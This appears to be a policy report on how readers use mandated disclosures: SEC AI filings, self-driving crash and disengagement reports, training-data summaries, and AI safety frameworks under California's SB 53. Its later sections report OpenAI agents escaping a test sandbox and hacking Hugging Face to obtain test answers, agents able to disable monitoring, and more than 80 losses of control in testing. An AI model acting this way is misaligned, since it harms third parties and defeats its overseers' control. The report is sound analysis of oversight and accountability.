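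The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are also looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI. But the SEC's enforcement actions of all kinds fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues) to 348 in fiscal 2026 (WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026). The agency's enforcement leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases.

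### When a few readers are enough

A shareholder who never opens a 10-K can still benefit when other people read it. Traders who act on a filing move the share price for everyone, and a fund's votes help to decide who runs the company. The number of human readers is therefore a poor measure of a filing's influence. It still matters that so few people check the text closely, because the news in Baxter's report was public for two months before the share price reflected it.

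Companies also change what they write when investors use programs to read their filings. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many investors added it to their programs. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers then cut back on those words, relative to companies with few. They didn't cut back in the same way on words from an older, general-purpose list. The new wording could make a report look better to a program even if the business hadn't improved.

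Bloomberg Government reports that some companies now also draft their filings so that a language model is more likely to miss or play down bad news. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has his students practise this by reordering paragraphs without rewriting them, since some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

Investors read filings to make money, which limits how much their reading helps anyone else. A hedge fund has little reason to care whether a company's hiring software rejects too many women unless a lawsuit or scandal would hurt the share price. A public register of algorithms could also have an effect with only a few dozen readers, but they would need a strong reason other than profit to look for problems, because no one makes money by noticing that a welfare agency has reworded its entry.

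## Crash and disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Register entries and company filings mostly describe systems or the risks they pose. Crash reports record outcomes, as do the moderation records that platforms file in Europe and the incident reports that some AI developers must now file. If readers want outcomes more than descriptions, crash reports should get more use than a register of algorithms.

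Two American regulators collect reports on self-driving cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that can order carmakers to recall unsafe vehicles, has required crash reports since 2021. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required them since 2014 and, until 2026, also collected reports of disengagements, when control passes from the automated system to a human driver.

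### Which crashes companies must report

The federal reporting duty comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since June 16, 2025, and applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. Unlike an employer in New York, a carmaker on the list can't decide for itself that the rule doesn't cover it.

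The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least under certain conditions, as in the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. Level 2 systems steer and control speed, but a human driver must stay attentive throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is an example. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, so it can't leave out a crash because the software handed over control at the last moment. The deadline depends on the harm and the technology:

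| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of next month | No report |
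| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from a news story or a customer's complaint. The company must report the crash even if it hasn't verified the facts.

Each report gives the vehicle, the month, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit, any injuries and a written narrative. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reposts the narrative of an October 2026 crash in Atlanta. A Waymo car stopped for a pickup truck that was driving the wrong way up a one-way street. The truck's trailer scraped the stationary car, and the passenger went to hospital with minor injuries. The published text omits the day and the street names, but readers can still form a view of who was at fault, a kind of judgment that the EU's moderation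 records rarely allow.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. In the order, NHTSA cites the *Argus Leader* ruling and states that it gives no assurance of privacy for any other field, so companies can't rely on that ruling to keep those fields secret. NHTSA publishes the data monthly in files anyone can download.

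A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. These maximums are far higher than those under New York's hiring law.

California's collision rule had a lower threshold than the federal one. It gave companies testing self-driving cars ten days to report any crash that caused injury, death or property damage, however slight.

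### What the industry asked for

NHTSA's 2023 amendment already included some changes that the industry had sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). NHTSA conceded much more in its 2025 amendment. Before that, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten to update the report. They objected that this kept staff on call at weekends and made errors more likely. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* accepts that this was a burden and adds that the agency's own follow-up often didn't start for several days.

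NHTSA also stopped requiring two companies to report the same crash, dropped Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and introduced the $1,000 threshold. It estimates that reporting time fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejects a proposal to exempt Level 2 systems altogether, because reports about them had informed numerous investigations. It also rejects a trade group's request for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days.

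Most of the lost reports probably had little value. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. In 429 of them, the automated vehicle was stopped before the impact, and most of those crashes were too minor for a police report.

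Until 2025, every named company had to file a report each month, even if only to state that it knew of no crashes. Now outsiders can't tell from a month without reports whether a company had no crashes or failed to report them. The reporting thresholds also changed in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that could come from the new rules alone.

### Late, duplicate and false reports

Companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems from mid-June to the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency expects about 5,425 and 3,704, respectively, in a full year. It describes the Level 2 estimate as consistent with the reports it has received, but that is hard to reconcile with 787 in six and a half months unless reporting rose sharply in 2026 or the two figures count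 different things.

Duplicates inflated the older data. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates as new records and General Motors, for example, had reported every crash that its robotaxi company Cruise had already reported.

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla had submitted many of these reports in a single batch. It blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

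Other crashes may never be reported. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner tells it. A company whose cars send back detailed data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are no safer. Senator Markey's office also wrote to NHTSA that a severe crash can destroy the device that would have alerted Tesla, which reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

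Cruise is the main case of false reporting. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, and in November the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000.

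Video exposed the omission, which readers could not have found from the reports alone. NHTSA compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, but in May 2026 it declined to require independent verification because this would delay the reports and add to companies' work. The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits hurt it far more, because it had to stop carrying passengers without a driver.

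### Crashes per million miles

Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars and 41 of driverless Cruise cars from 2021 to 2024 that were, or might have been, serious enough for a police report. Readers can't tell from these counts whose cars were safer without knowing how far each company drove, and NHTSA doesn't require companies to report that distance. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies publish very little or nothing.

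Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in those years, so its rate was 64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives 0.32, which means that Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. (The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 60 to 75 percent.)

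Nobody can calculate Cruise's crash rate from public federal data, because the data don't include its driverless mileage. Thirty-two of its 41 crashes were in San Francisco, where human drivers had 2.40 crashes per million miles. Cruise's rate there would have been 8.0 if it had driven 4 million driverless miles, more than three times the human rate, but only 0.8, a third of the human rate, if it had driven 40 million.

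Counting the crashes also takes judgment, because people don't report every minor crash to the police. More than half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported to police. Companies had reported 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that met the study's basic conditions. Using all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human figure, but the comparison would be unfair. The researchers therefore read every narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. This was slow and subjective, and nearly all the narratives had redactions, some of them complete.

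The result is more robust than the method might suggest. Waymo's rate would match the human one only if about 203 of the 372 crashes warranted a police report, more than three times as many as the researchers accepted. They also counted 39 doubtful cases against Waymo. The mix of cities doesn't explain the gap either, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove reduces it only to about 67 percent.

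Results varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less common overall, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside.

Waymo's researchers have published similar comparisons in peer-reviewed journals, and Teoh and colleagues cite one that found a rate 55 percent lower. The newer result is more credible because its authors are independent, but they still had to rely on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage. The institute wants NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location. NHTSA refused a similar request in May 2026, saying it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons.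 Unlike outsiders, NHTSA can ask a company for its mileage during an investigation.

### Why California gave up counting disengagements

California required companies that tested self-driving cars there to report each year how far the cars had driven in autonomous mode and how often they had disengaged, with the date, type of road and cause of each disengagement. Reporters and analysts used these figures to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

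The ranking was unreliable because companies decided what to count. The rule covered cases where the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. A cautious company might report every time a driver grabbed the wheel, while another might report only the times it later concluded the car would have hit something.

Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each. The first drives in a busy city centre, where its drivers take control 100 times, and it reports every case. The second drives in quiet suburbs, where its drivers take control 40 times, and it reports only the ten it considers necessary for safety. The first company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 10,000, although their cars are equally capable. The measure also gave companies a reason to avoid difficult roads and to discourage test drivers from stepping in early,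 which could make testing more dangerous.

California's DMV eventually agreed with the critics and dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The document describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's own definition was narrower. Given this mismatch, it is not surprising that companies also differed on what counted as a disengagement.

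California approved the replacement rules on April 28, 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A test driver's takeover now has to be reported only if it responds to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking, stuck vehicles, collisions and miles travelled, according to Automotive Fleet, although the exact duties depend on the permit type. If the DMV publishes these figures by company, researchers could calculate crash rates for robotaxi firms that don't volunteer their mileage. But NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls a patchwork of state ones, so the new reporting requirements may not last.

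### Who uses the crash reports

The main reader is NHTSA. It estimates that its staff will spend 15 minutes each on three quarters of the reports and an average of two hours each on the rest, or about 6,580 hours a year. That is roughly the work of three full-time employees. No register of algorithms seems to have anyone paid to read every entry.

NHTSA says that its follow-up with companies on the reports between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. It doesn't list the investigations or recalls, so outsiders can't check how much the reports contributed to each. The link is clearer in an earlier case. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the crash reports as the reason the agency opened a preliminary investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024. The investigation examined whether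 Tesla's software recognises when glare or fog has blinded its cameras and warns the driver.

Outsiders also use the reports, but more narrowly. The most substantial example is comparisons with human drivers, which reach a wider audience through coverage such as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Nearly all of these comparisons concern Waymo, because only Waymo supplies the mileage needed to make them. NHTSA doesn't seem to publish download figures, so the number of people who open the files is unknown.

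Journalists and bloggers often lack good mileage figures to compare with crash counts. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, relays a count of eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched its Cybercab service, which means little without the distance driven. The newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, compares NHTSA's reports with Tesla's own mileage. It concludes that crashes are rising faster than miles, and it finds the same trend in Tesla's safety reports. That may be right, but a company that repairs its data collection, as Tesla said it had, will report more crashes even if its cars crash no more often.

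Crash reports have therefore led to more traceable action than the algorithm registers have, but the type of data may not be the main reason. NHTSA has staff to read the reports and the power to act on them, while a journalist who finds a troubling entry in the Dutch register can only write about it. Researchers can also use police records to compare the cars with human drivers. Few governments keep similar records of how often human caseworkers wrongly accuse people of fraud, so error rates for a welfare algorithm would be harder to interpret.

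Outcome data such as crash reports can also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving past a stopped school bus. The order didn't require Waymo to report the incident because there was no crash. Waymo recalled the software, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 6, 2026, into whether the repair had worked (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Six months before opening that inquiry, the agency had declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies.

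## Safety frameworks and training-data summaries from AI developers

Developers of large AI models have to disclose what data they trained a model on and how they plan to keep it from causing a disaster. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) and Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act cover training data, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers safety. The oldest of these duties dates from August 2025, so there is much more evidence on whether developers published the documents than on what anyone did with them.

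### What the laws require

| | AB 2013 | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU | Developers of the most powerful models |
| What they publish | Documentation of training data | Summary of training data on an official template | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
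| Start date | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2025 for new models, August 2, 2027 for older ones | January 1, 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | None of its own | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Who enforces it | Probably the state attorney general, under general consumer law | The EU's AI Office, since August 2, 2026 | The state attorney general |

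AB 2013 covers both free and paid systems released since 2022. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, requires developers to post documentation again before each new release or substantial modification. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists 12 items the documentation must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law requires only a "high-level summary", which it doesn't define. The law may also cover companies that materially modify someone else's model, so nobody has a list of everyone who should publish.

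The EU duty applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The template is a six-page Word document. A provider ticks a size band for each type of data, such as text or images, and states which of six kinds of source it used: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, data from its own web crawler, user data and synthetic data. It also describes how it respects limits on text and data mining and how it removes illegal content. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission won't audit the content but can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of scientists. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that a recent law postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems (which are to have their own public database) but didn't change when enforcement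 of the training-data duty starts.

Under SB 53, a developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risks", as Fortune (2026) reports. These are risks of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The developer decides what the framework contains but must then follow it and must not make misleading statements about its compliance.

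SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. They send these reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and don't have to publish them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's law sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which neither California law requires.

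### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

Goodwin compared the AB 2013 documents of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, two weeks after the deadline:

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Broad categories, no named datasets | Broad categories, no named datasets |
| Method of collecting public data | No information | A general-purpose web crawler |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright", some is in the public domain | Others may hold rights in some public content, some is in the public domain |
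| Data from outside partners | Yes | Yes |
| Personal information | Possibly, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | Possibly, but only "incidentally" and to teach the model language |
| Aggregate consumer information | Possibly, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | Possibly, but not to identify or target individuals |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's document is longer and follows the statute's numbered list, but most of the extra text explains or justifies practices. Goodwin suspects that the explanations about personal data are meant to prevent privacy complaints. Apart from the web crawler, the two documents disclose much the same information about the data.

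It is less clear whether Google published a summary by the deadline. In mid-January, Goodwin noted a lack of documents from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, lists Google among the companies that published on time and describes its summary as similar to OpenAI's. Google may have posted its summary somewhere Goodwin didn't look. AI CERTs also reports that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, declined to publish and sued.

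The EU summaries can be used to compare companies roughly, because the template covers several of the same items for each. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared the summaries available in July 2026. OpenAI and xAI both answered yes to all six questions about kinds of source. Google left three of the six blank, which doesn't mean the answer is no.

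At least one outsider read an AB 2013 document closely. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that an AI detector classified all of Anthropic's text as AI-written, and that the PDF's title still began with "[DRAFT]". Detectors can be wrong, and AI-written text can still be accurate. The "[DRAFT]" label is better evidence that nobody checked the file carefully before posting it.

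### xAI's challenge

xAI sued the California attorney general around the time AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. It also calls the law unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't define terms such as "high-level" and "data point", according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. To show that training data is valuable and secret, the company points to court orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that restricted such data to the parties' lawyers, PPC Land reports.

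A federal district court denied xAI's request to block the law, and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against corporate concentration, joined a brief supporting the state.

Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think xAI's trade secret argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic have complied, apparently without revealing anything sensitive. This assumes that their documents satisfy the law, which no court seems to have decided. If a few general paragraphs are enough, xAI could publish them with little harm to itself, but they would be of little use to readers. If the law requires a list of datasets, xAI's argument is stronger and the other two companies may not have complied.

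xAI has since weakened its own case. Its EU summary for Grok 4.5 discloses the size band of its data and whether it used licensed, user and synthetic data, and AB 2013 requires similar facts. The company can still object to other items, such as the dates when it first used each dataset.

### Grading the first EU summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for every training-data summary published under the EU rule. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model pages, technical reports and the legal sections of company websites. By January 12, 2026, more than five months after the rule began to apply, they had found five summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

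Four of the five carried a clear label. The fifth was a file that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. The file resembled the template but didn't mention the AI Act. The researchers included it because a reader looking for the summary would probably assume this was it.

They graded each document on 242 metrics, such as whether it named the provider and whether an answer was clear. They scored each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave important ones more weight. "Transparency" combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and "usefulness" combines accessibility and comprehension.

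| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft lost points for missing sections and evasive answers. On the use of public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bielik's developers lost points for referring readers to other documents instead of describing their public data in the summary.

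The grades are less exact than they look. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores with the first, so there are no independent ratings to compare. The overall scores also don't match the paper's stated method, which is to average the scores for each section of the form. For usefulness, SmolLM3's section scores average about 70 percent, not the reported 86, and Bielik's average about 83 percent, not the reported 71. Using these averages would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3, with Phi-4 still last. The reported scores may include weights that the paper doesn't describe.

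A developer can also get a high grade without revealing much. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, so most of the form's detailed questions didn't apply to it. The researchers graded answers partly on "correctness", but they had no access to the training data, so they couldn't know whether an answer was true.

The study shows that the form isn't too hard to fill in, because small teams of open-source developers completed it while the richest companies in the industry had published nothing.

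### From five summaries to 80

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summary in March 2026. By late July, all three and Meta had each published at least one. When enforcement began in August, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the quality study, also mentioned summaries from Anthropic and Mistral in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. If the lab was right about which summaries were due, about two thirds existed (39 of 59). The lab has since found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

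The delay has two plausible explanations. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, stresses the timetable. Developers have until August 2027 to publish a summary for models on the market before August 2025, so a developer with no summary may not have released a new model since then. Blankvoort and colleagues think the large companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission couldn't fine anyone.

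The second explanation fits OpenAI and Google better. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of training data in the documents that came with these models. In March, the researchers still couldn't find a summary for Gemini 3 Pro, though Google eventually published one. The most likely reason for the change is that possible fines were getting closer, but the count also rose because developers released more models and the researchers got better at finding summaries.

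The summaries are still hard to find. The AI Act requires a summary to appear in the same context as the model, but there is no central list. The Dublin group found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. Formats also vary. Maynard collected PDFs, a plain text file and an interactive web page whose answers he had to extract from the source code.

A missing summary can also be a case of null compliance. Maynard couldn't find a training-data summary for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released after the duty began. The duty applies only if Moonshot put the model on the EU market, and Maynard didn't know whether it had.

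The AI Office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The post adds that some requests were about safety, while others were about copyright and transparency and went mainly to providers that had skipped voluntary talks or published no summary. No fine seems to have followed yet.

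### Three disclosure fallacies

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers make three mistakes in laws on training data: they require disclosures that can't achieve the law's stated goal (the "specification gap"), they don't ensure that the disclosures are accurate (the "enforcement gap"), and they assume that publication will change how developers behave or what the public understands (the "outcome gap"). The documents published so far support the first criticism strongly and the second in part, and it is too early to test the third.

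A novelist could not learn from OpenAI's two training-data disclosures whether the company trained its model on her book. In its AB 2013 document, OpenAI says that some of the data may be under copyright. In its EU summary, it adds that it used licensed data and its own crawler. The novelist would need what Shen and colleagues call "membership access", the ability to submit a text and find out whether it was in the training data. AB 2013 and the EU template require only descriptions of the data, which is a lower level of transparency.

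The size bands in the EU template have a similar weakness. The top band for text covers anything over 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Six of the 11 models in Maynard's July comparison were in it, including GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, a small open model. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

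Some answers are more informative. OpenAI and Meta disclosed that they train on user data, and OpenAI specified that this includes ChatGPT data. That could help someone decide what to type into a chatbot. The specification gap is also smaller for open models. Apertus used public datasets, so the novelist can search them for her book if she can download them.

The threat of fines does seem to have led developers to produce documents, but enforcing accuracy is harder because outsiders can rarely check what a developer says about its data. A model can learn from a text without repeating it, and questioning the model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues point out that omissions are especially hard to detect. If a developer lists eight datasets but used ten, a researcher with access to the eight can test whether the model learned from them, but cannot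 know what else to test for.

A complaint from an insider, such as a data supplier or a worker who labelled the data, may be the best chance of exposing a false summary. The lawyers Hirst and Hossain report that California's attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws, and these staff could investigate such a complaint.

Nobody seems to have traced a lawsuit, a licensing deal or a change in training practice to one of these summaries, but most of the large developers' EU summaries are less than a year old, and copyright cases take longer than that. The known readers are researchers, lawyers and bloggers, and most of their published work is about the summaries' defects. Maynard cites a coalition of 38 organisations of creators and rights holders, which complained that the EU's rules don't give its members enough information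 to exercise their rights.

### The Midas Project's allegation

A safety framework is easier to use against a company than a training-data summary is, because the framework contains promises that readers can compare with what the company reports when it releases a model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. Its two main levels are "High" and, above it, "Critical". On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and said this was the first model it would treat as High for cybersecurity. The company couldn't show that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

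Within days the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which obliges a developer to follow its own framework. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models at this level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

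Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's release report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI describes how it monitors the model's use inside the company, and concedes that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards because it reviews activity only afterwards and can't prevent harm. In a note, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods.

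OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. But OpenAI acknowledged in the release report that it had no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing long tasks alone, and that the company should have fixed unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

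OpenAI conceded that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy, which gives the critics some support. But it would be hard to prove that OpenAI knowingly broke a promise if the promise had two reasonable readings.

The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed. Nolan doesn't mention a formal filing by the Midas Project, so the office may not have been obliged to respond.

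The dispute also shows a weakness in SB 53. Developers write the promises that bind them and can rewrite them later. OpenAI said in the release report that future versions of its framework would state its narrower reading more clearly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor, since a company can adopt any plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. A company that expects critics to quote its framework has a reason to make it vaguer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to KQED. Competition could explain this just as well as the law.

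### An attack that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The attack revived the February dispute. OpenAI had defended itself by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models in the July attack had worked independently for days. OpenAI therefore couldn't use the same defence for the new models, though it may have been right about the earlier one. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reports that several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development. Johnston agreed but noted that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels",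 which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the level.

OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly but didn't have to report it under California's SB 53. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

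### What California's lawsuit relies on

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Both laws are much older than SB 53, which does not appear in the opening allegations.

Those allegations rely on OpenAI's other public statements rather than on documents that a disclosure law required. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Like the AI-washing cases against listed companies, the lawsuit compares a company's claims with its conduct. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's October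 report that agents (AI systems that act with little human direction) could disable its monitoring, and a later research paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. No disclosure law seems to have required either document.

The state could still use mandated documents in its case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies", which may include the Preparedness Framework. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could support the state's claim.

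According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the state's investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state says that even with subpoenas, it received mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

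OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had responded openly, with detailed technical reports and independent ones.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Counting each customer the statements misled as a violation would give a far higher total.

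OpenAI's voluntary reports gave the state material to quote against the company. When KQED reported on the attack in July, Google DeepMind, xAI and several other developers had disclosed no similar incidents, though they may have had some.

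## What separates the disclosures that are used from those that are not

The table compares the eight disclosure regimes. An empty cell means there seems to be no evidence, and the last column shows the weakest step in each regime, from production of the disclosure to a change in conduct.

| Case | Who decides scope | Where it is published | System or outcomes | Who checks | Best production figure | Main readers | Weakest link |
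|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | Each employer | Employers' websites | Outcomes | City department, mostly after complaints | 18 of 391 employers (autumn 2023) | Researchers, journalists | Production |
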